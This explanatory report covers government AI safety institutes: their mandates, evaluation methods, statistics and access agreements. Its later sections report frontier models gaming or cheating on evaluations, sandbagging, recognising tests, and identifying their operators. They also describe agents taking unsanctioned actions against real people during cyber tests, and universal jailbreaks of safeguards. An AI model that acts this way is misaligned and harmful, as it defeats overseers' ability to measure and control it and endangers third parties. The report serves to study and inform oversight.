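# Government AI safety and evaluation institutes: their mandates, funding and changes of direction since 2024

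## Why did governments set up AI safety institutes?

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and does the research those tests require. Britain and the United States announced the first two within days of each other in early November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024, and about a dozen governments now have an institute or something close to one. The British institute, AISI, opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and has since had two other names.

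### Who could check a model in 2023

The British government had little expertise in frontier AI when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in June 2023 to chair a new taskforce on AI. Hogarth wrote in the taskforce's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that only one of the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that May that nobody in government could get the technology right. Hogarth quoted the remark and replied that this had to change if society was to come through the next few years well.

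A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at its time, so the models that worried ministers in 2023 would not count as frontier models now. Few people outside the companies that built these models could examine them. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test before release whether their models could replicate and adapt on their own, but this depended on the companies' cooperation. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of AISI, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and governments and other outsiders could not verify the results.

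British officials gave several reasons for involving the state. Hogarth, the taskforce chair, wrote that without tests from a neutral third party, "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". In the founding paper, the UK government added that companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that ministers could not make good policy for a technology they understood so poorly. It also argued that testers can judge whether a model gives real help to somebody building a weapon only if they know what real help would look like, and that much of this knowledge is too sensitive to leave government.

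Of these arguments, only the one about secrecy specifically supports a government laboratory. A private auditor with no stake in the result could also address the problem of developers checking their own models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that such firms should do most audits. It says that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, adapt slowly to new kinds of model, and would hold too much power over AI if they did all the checking. It accepts that the British and American testing has been valuable, and would have governments set baseline standards.

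The early British record is some evidence against the pessimism about hiring. By May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, up from one eleven months earlier. Getting information from developers has proved harder. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property. Running tests on a finished model gives a government team only part of what the developer knows.

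The case for the institutes also rested on when models should be tested. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) set out three problems: dangerous abilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them, it is hard to stop a model from causing harm once it is in use, and models can spread quickly. Together these problems make a case for pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. The case is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) so that anyone can run and test the model without asking. One example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, according to NIST. A company that hosts its own model can add a safeguard soon after discovering a problem, but it can't add one to copies on other people's computers.

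### Four jobs, and which of them the institutes got

A public AI safety body can do four different jobs, and much of the later argument about the institutes comes from people expecting an institute to do a job it wasn't given.

- Research: working out how to measure dangerous abilities, and how to make models safer.
- Testing: running those measurements on particular models.
- Standard-setting: writing down what a good test or a good safeguard looks like, so that companies and other testers can follow it.
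- Enforcement: making companies comply, for instance by demanding documents, imposing fines or blocking a release.

Testing comes in two main kinds. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or giving laboratory advice. Safeguard testing measures how well a model's protections stop it from helping with harmful requests. A model's capabilities don't determine how well protected it is, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

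*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compares AI safety with car safety. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. For AI, leading companies agreed voluntarily under President Biden to share details of their models with the new institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines.

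The first institutes were given research, testing and, above all in the United States, some standard-setting, but no enforcement powers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese bodies and lists the absence of regulatory powers among their defining traits. (The European Union's AI Office, which dates from the same period, does regulate.) The paper presents this absence as having advantages, because a small group of experts without powers to punish can move quickly, recruit researchers who would avoid a large bureaucracy, and stay out of some political fights. It also suggests that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refused a request might face a stricter law later. This is plausible, but it means that access depends on companies believing a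 stricter law could come.

### Britain: from the taskforce to Bletchley Park

The British taskforce began as an effort to promote AI adoption, not as a safety body. Ministers told the UK Parliament in September 2023 that they had announced it earlier that year "to help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI". By the time they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, its work was mostly about risk. Its advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so national security was part of the project well before its name included the word "security". Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had by then promised the taskforce what the UK government called "deep model access".

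Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also said governments would develop "relevant public sector capability".

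A smaller group went further on the second day. Ten countries and the European Union, this time without China, met ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The UK government's summary, *Safety Testing* (2023), records their agreement that the risks of new models should be assessed before and after deployment. Governments accepted an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". This commits them to see that tests happen, within each country's laws, but does not oblige a company to hand over a model.

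Britain launched AISI at the same summit by turning the taskforce into a permanent institute. The UK government gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advanced quickly or in ways that nobody had expected. The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Its first evaluations would probably cover four areas:

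- abilities that could help criminals or attackers, for example in hacking, chemistry or biology;
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, manipulation and harm to democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist correction.

Effects on society had equal standing with the other items in this list. That and the paper's working definitions are relevant to the change of direction in 2025. The paper defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, and included psychological, social and economic harms. AI security, which was also in scope, had a much narrower meaning, roughly the protection of AI systems themselves from attack, damage and theft.

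The UK government also said that AISI "is not a regulator". The institute would not declare any system safe, because tests might miss abilities or overrate safeguards, and it would not be responsible for decisions about release. Its mission was to test frontier models, but it had no guaranteed access to them when it launched. Ministers wrote that they would seek the same priority access for the institute that companies had pledged to the taskforce.

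Ministers still had an economic motive. They expected safer AI to lead more people and firms in Britain to use it, which was close to the taskforce's original purpose.

### The United States: an executive order and an institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers civil rights, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI as well as testing. Its first principle is that AI must be "safe and secure", which Biden said required "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations".

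In his executive order, Biden gave the Department of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to write guidelines for safe development, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and set out procedures for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. This standard-setting work suited NIST, which had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. NIST (2024) described the framework as a voluntary resource.

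In the other part, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had fitted safeguards. Until officials set better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly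 of biological sequences.

Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, which would mostly be their own. The Federal Register text required developers to report results under guidelines that NIST would write, but the reporting rule gave no official the right to set the tests. It also made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for the reporting, and the Secretary had offices other than NIST that could run it. *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, the US Department of Commerce's description of its tasks under the order, listed NIST beside the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and described a combination of reporting requirements and voluntary measures.

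The US Department of Commerce announced the institute that same week, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for the summit. The institute would "lead the U.S. government's efforts on AI safety and trust", and in particular would evaluate the most advanced models (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Its specific tasks mainly concerned standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide places where researchers could test models. This mandate focused less on surprise than the British mission did and more on guidelines, as one might expect from a body inside a standards agency.

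Testing became more prominent in May 2024, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategy for the institute. The strategy was based on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute planned to test advanced models itself, partly because the field lacked standard measurements and mature testing methods.

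### Seoul, and the position at the end of 2024

Raimondo timed that strategy for the second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024. There, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union praised the new institutes and said they wanted to link them in an international network. Their statement, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), describes the institutes as bodies that "facilitate AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The description omits enforcement, and its "and/or" left each government free to choose among research, testing and guidance.

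At Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), each promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would treat as intolerable. In the extreme case, the UK government reported, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate". Ministers meanwhile agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these might cover help with chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight. An institute's tests could in principle show that a model had crossed such a threshold, but the company would still decide how to respond.

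By the end of 2024 the two founding institutes were operating. The UK AI Safety Institute had begun pre-deployment testing by February of that year. The US Department of Commerce had staffed its institute and gathered a consortium of about 280 members around it. The international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November, though CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* that the Seoul statement had not defined specific goals for it.

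When Araujo and colleagues surveyed the institutes in October 2024, only Britain's had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had the most detailed plans and showed some signs of having started, while Japan's expected to rely on tests that others had developed. Araujo and colleagues also reported critics' complaints that the institutes neglected bias, fairness and national competitiveness, duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, and were close enough to AI companies to put their impartiality in doubt.

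Executive Order 14110 remained in force until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it. A further order that month required officials to review everything that agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

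## What do the institutes test, and how?

Testers do most of the work in an evaluation before they can use the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives the fullest public account of the procedure. Staff choose a risk, work out how a model could contribute to it, write tasks and outline the final report. The developer then gives them access for a limited period, and they run the tests, check the results and report to the company and to government. Each step can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to what the model can do.

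### From a risk to a task

AISI's testers start by working out how harm could come about, including who might cause it, what that person currently lacks, and where a model could help. For cyber risks, they draw up these scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, and list the abilities a model would need in each one, according to AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025). For loss of control, they borrow methods from nuclear and aviation safety, such as fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. A test score is hard to interpret without such a scenario. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles is worrying only if somebody can explain which real attacks it makes easier, and for whom.

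The tasks should also fit the scenario. If the concern is an amateur, the prompts should read like an amateur's, and AISI suggests taking them from records of inexperienced people using a model. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills. They then have to show that success at the substitute predicts success at the dangerous task, but for the worst harms there is very little real-world data to check this against.

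The basic cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a random string, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to find it by exploiting a weakness. A program can check the answer, so these tests are easy to repeat, but each one covers only a narrow skill. AISI has therefore also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long series of steps, as a real intruder would.

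The biology and chemistry tests in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, include two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Models also write protocols (step-by-step instructions for laboratory experiments), which are scored out of ten for feasibility. A protocol that scores below five is missing something essential. AISI tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check whether the scores were accurate.

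AISI tests autonomy by breaking it into smaller abilities. RepliBench, its benchmark for self-replication, has separate tasks for getting a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy of the model on it and keeping that copy running. Separate tasks give an earlier warning than a single test of the whole sequence, which every model might fail until one suddenly passed. However, a model with a high average score might still be unable to do all the steps in a row.

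A model may also do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Developers train on text from the internet, where public benchmarks end up, and a memorised answer looks the same as a skilled one. Institutes therefore keep some tasks private. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, the British team used 47 cyber challenges, of which 32 were private and 15 came from a public competition. In July 2026, NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on "blind" data their developers have not trained them on. Defense One (2026) reported that the programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so its scope is wider than the dangerous abilities discussed here.

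DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026, also relies on unseen questions. The company Scale AI developed it with the US centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which chose chemistry as the subject. Experts compiled 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern.

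The 67% accuracy score measures knowledge of chemistry. Scale's research lead said the team also wanted to study uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model's help than without it. Accuracy alone doesn't measure uplift, because the model's correct answers may be ones a novice could have looked up.

### Access and time

An institute usually needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, but not to test an open-weight one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, reports a test of a model from outside the UK and the US.

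Test results depend on the kind of access an institute has. AISI wants both the version of a model that the public will use and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off the filters around the model and to fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular kind of task. Without this access, a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user would eventually reach. In its Trends Report, AISI says that it often has no access to fine-tuning, and that this is one reason its results may be too low.

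If a developer logs the prompts that an institute sends, the test questions are no longer private, so AISI has sought guarantees against logging. AISI also holds commercially sensitive information about unreleased products. To protect it, AISI gives each main company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name and restricts which staff can see what.

Time is often the main constraint on testing. AISI's 2024 plan sorted tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend one to two weeks adapting their methods and having experts question the model. Full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with studies of human users, takes several weeks. A company with a launch date may not leave enough time for these slow tests, although they come closest to real use.

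AISI's main approach is to do as much as possible before it gets access to a model. Staff write and approve the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report in advance. AISI compares this to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a method before they see the data. It has also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier version that resembles the final model, though how similar the two versions have to be is an open question.

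The o1 test shows how a short testing window can limit the findings. The version that US AISI and UK AISI received in late 2024 had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff ran the tests, adjusted their software to work around the faults, practised on a separate set of tasks and ran everything again. Both institutes still warned that a version with better tool use might score higher, and UK AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

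### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, fine-tune the model where the developer allows it, and build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. They do this because a serious attacker would too. They practise on tasks that don't count towards the result, since tuning a system on the test itself would inflate the score.

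The effect can be large. AISI staff once spent two weeks improving the scaffolding for a leading model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points. The best scaffolding also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that a basic version needed. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and testers use them to measure how much computing a run consumes.)

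Letting a model work for longer matters even more. AISI measures the effect with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the strongest models of mid-2026 had a horizon on narrow cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours when testers stopped each run at 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours when they allowed 50 million. No model finished one of AISI's cyber ranges with a limit below 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit stops models before they can finish the tasks that would reveal the most worrying abilities.

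The token budget AISI sets for its tests also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. AISI measured the 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million, the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper.

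More computing doesn't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. AISI now tests at several budgets and treats a score that is still rising when the tokens run out as a lower bound. Older results from a single small budget, including most from 2024 and 2025, should also be treated as lower bounds.

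### Running and grading

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a framework it built and released as open-source software in spring 2024. Inspect handles prompts, conversations, tools and grading. AISI later added a library of dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for isolating agents from other computers, and Inspect Scout, which helps staff search the records of test runs. Other evaluators can rerun a test written in Inspect without rebuilding it if the tasks are public. The US AI Safety Institute used Inspect in late 2024 to run Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking challenges that Stanford researchers assembled.

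Each run is a loop. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a command. The software executes the command in an isolated virtual environment, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. In the American test of o1, the loop continued until the model submitted the flag or had produced 100 messages.

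Open-ended answers need judgement to mark, unlike flags, which are either right or wrong. AISI uses a second language model to compare each open-ended answer with a marking guide written by experts, and staff calibrate this automatic grader against human scores. Staff also need to read transcripts of the runs, because a model that refuses a task or encounters a broken tool gets the same zero as one that lacks the skill. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI study of 6,390 transcripts, found refusals and faulty tools among the problems.

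The field has few agreed rules for any of this. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from early 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". (CAISI was the US centre's name at the time.)

Even a perfectly graded test leaves statistical uncertainty. Suppose an institute gives a model 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The model solves 10 tasks every time, another 10 in two attempts out of ten, and the remaining 20 never.

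- The average success rate for one attempt, or Pass@1, is (10 × 1 + 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0) / 40 = 30%.
- The share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts, or Pass@10, is 20 / 40 = 50%.

The more useful figure depends on the scenario. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked can try again, so Pass@10 better reflects the danger. Pass@1 is the better guide when someone is following laboratory instructions, because they can't check as easily whether an answer is good.

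The standard error estimates how much such an average would typically vary if the institute picked a different 40 tasks of the same kind. It equals the standard deviation of the 40 success rates divided by √(40 − 1). For Pass@1 that is 0.412 / 6.24 = 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points, and for Pass@10 it is 8.0 points. A rough 95% range extends two standard errors each way, which puts Pass@1 between 17% and 43%. Running each task 100 times would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Using four times as many tasks would halve the standard error. A test with 600 questions, like DualChem, has a standard error of about 2 points if each answer is either right or wrong.

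### The joint tests of 2024

The real Cybench results for o1 look much like the invented ones. US AISI and UK AISI reported these figures, each with its standard error:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 45.0% ± 8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.8% ± 6.9 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| o1-preview | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26.2% ± 6.5 | 32.5% ± 7.6 |
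| GPT-4o | 21.0% ± 5.8 | 27.5% ± 7.1 |

The averages alone are weak evidence that o1 was better than the October version of Claude, because the error ranges overlap. Comparing the models task by task is more informative, since they all faced the same tasks. Within ten attempts, o1 solved every task that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. Cyber specialists from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency also read transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

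In the British tests, by contrast, o1 did worse than the October version of Claude, if anything. On challenges at the level of a technical person without security training, o1 had a Pass@10 of 79%, against 90% for Claude. For tasks at the level of a security apprentice, the joint report gives o1's score as 46% in one place and 36% in another, with 46% for Claude. Both institutes tested o1 in the same weeks, but it ranked differently against Claude because they used different tasks, which is a good reason not to rank models on one institute's average.

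The American biology test used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. Without tools, o1 scored below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. Tools can change such a result. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a summary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reports on the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month earlier. Once the model had bioinformatics software, according to the summary, it matched and sometimes exceeded experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The summary also reports that testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases with publicly available methods.

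### Comparing models with people

To put models' scores in context, AISI also gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 1.6 times as high, or roughly 61%. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, the best models scored almost 1.9 times as high as the experts.

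Human baselines depend on how much time participants get, whether they may use the internet and whether they have any reason to try hard. For the o1 test, the American team had no controlled baseline. It used the fastest team's time on each challenge in the original competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, and the American team acknowledged that they were a noisy measure of difficulty.

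Uplift studies measure how much a model helps an amateur, which even a fair comparison with experts doesn't show. They give one group a model and another only the internet. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probability, so if, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% would have succeeded with a model. That is a big effect on writing a protocol, though somebody would still have to carry it out.

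AISI also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding doesn't prove that heavier use helped, because the keenest participants might have both asked more questions and worked more carefully. Such studies are slow and expensive, so institutes can't run one for every model. Instead, they use the studies to learn which automated scores should cause concern, and then track those scores.

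### Scores up to December 2026

The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures are more than a year old. AISI found that models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. On 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, the best score rose from under 5% for models of early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did well at obtaining money and computing power but much worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models of the time were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world.

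Cyber scores have risen fastest. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 the best averaged 50%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. Some of this rise comes from a change in method, because AISI allowed 50 million tokens for the expert tasks, 20 times the limit in its older tests.

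Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, which its predecessor had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck, but even one completion shows that a model is able to finish a range.

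The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It built harder ranges in response. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the two models with their cyber safeguards off, so the public would not get the same performance. The result largely removes AISI's earlier doubt about defended networks, at least for simulated ones. AISI can also no longer use its hardest test to distinguish between the strongest models.

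### Testing the safeguards

In safeguard tests, the institute's staff attack a model and record how much expert time they need to get forbidden answers from it. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works for a wide range of malicious requests. By December 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested.

Safeguards can still slow down misuse. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. Its experts got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes but needed more than 7 hours for the newer one's. A novice would presumably need much longer. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, though, and safeguards on other models from the same period failed quickly, as did the well-defended models' safeguards on subjects outside biology.

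A model's general ability explains little of how well it resists attacks. In data from a public competition, scores on a standard science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts in. Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone who downloads one can alter it. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive further training.

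### Models that recognise or cheat on a test

All these results assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. A model that recognised the test could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and an institute would then report that a dangerous ability was absent. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that sandbagged without being told to. It found no models reasoning about underperforming, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being evaluated and acted differently. The search covered only what models wrote, so it can't rule out sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text.

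Hiding the test from the model is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent inside an isolated test environment identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, despite countermeasures.

Cheating distorts results in the opposite direction. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task's rules or scope exclude, whether or not the model means to deceive. Every model in the analysis attempted it in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that how a model is trained matters. When asked afterwards, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking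 them doesn't solve the problem.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. CAISI, the US centre, has the same problem and built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. Testers working towards a release date may not have time for such checks. The checks may also become less reliable, since AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

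The tests can themselves cause harm. In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges using seven models, which had open internet access and their developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, partly because a human reviewer outside AISI was alert, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the actions. In some runs faulty instructions had made the task look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were fine.

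AISI had allowed internet access to make the tests realistic, because a human attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, starting to monitor runs as they happen and reassessing its test designs (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, and the incident raised the new question of what a model will do without being asked. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

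### Who gets the results

The institutes report their findings to the developer first, ideally while it can still make changes. US AISI and UK AISI gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1's release. Companies can most easily act on findings about weak safeguards. UK AISI also briefs British policymakers, national security partners and the US government.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that for its first two years the institute shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls the December 2025 report AISI's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are evolving. That report combined results from more than 30 models and named none of them in its own test results. AISI's 2026 cyber evaluations do name the model, and they give the number of attempts and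 often the token budget, so readers can judge how far to rely on a score.

AISI still withholds details of its high-risk tasks, and it published none of its biology findings on o1. This secrecy keeps dangerous information from spreading and keeps the tasks out of training data, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking how good the tasks were.

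## What legal power do the institutes have to test a model?

Neither AISI nor the US centre can compel a company to hand over an unreleased model. Both rely on voluntary agreements for access. Governments have other powers over AI companies, and in June 2026 the US government used one to force two models off the market. In the European Union, the AI Office has the legal power to demand documents and access to a model, and the European Commission can fine a company that refuses.

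### What the agreements cover

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first two agreements, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate abilities and risks and how to reduce the risks, and the institute would work closely with the UK's AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute could not have gone to court if a company had withheld a model.

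NIST's announcement did not define a "major" model or specify how long before release the institute would get access to one. A company could therefore meet the announced terms by giving access a few days before launch, too late for full red-teaming.

CAISI, as the US centre was by then called, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail on the depth of access than the 2024 announcement did. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials concerned with AI and national security. The agreements also support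 testing in classified environments. Besides safety, they are meant to give the government a clear picture of international competition in AI.

Around the same time, CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. The 2024 versions had built on President Biden's executive order and companies' voluntary commitments to his administration. The new administration could therefore renegotiate the terms without a vote in Congress.

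Neither announcement mentions a duty to publish results. Under the 2024 terms, the institute gives the company feedback, and the 2026 terms add information-sharing within government. A company has good reason to insist on confidentiality before showing anyone an unreleased product. But confidentiality also means that an institute could find a serious problem and the company could release the model anyway, without the public knowing about the problem.

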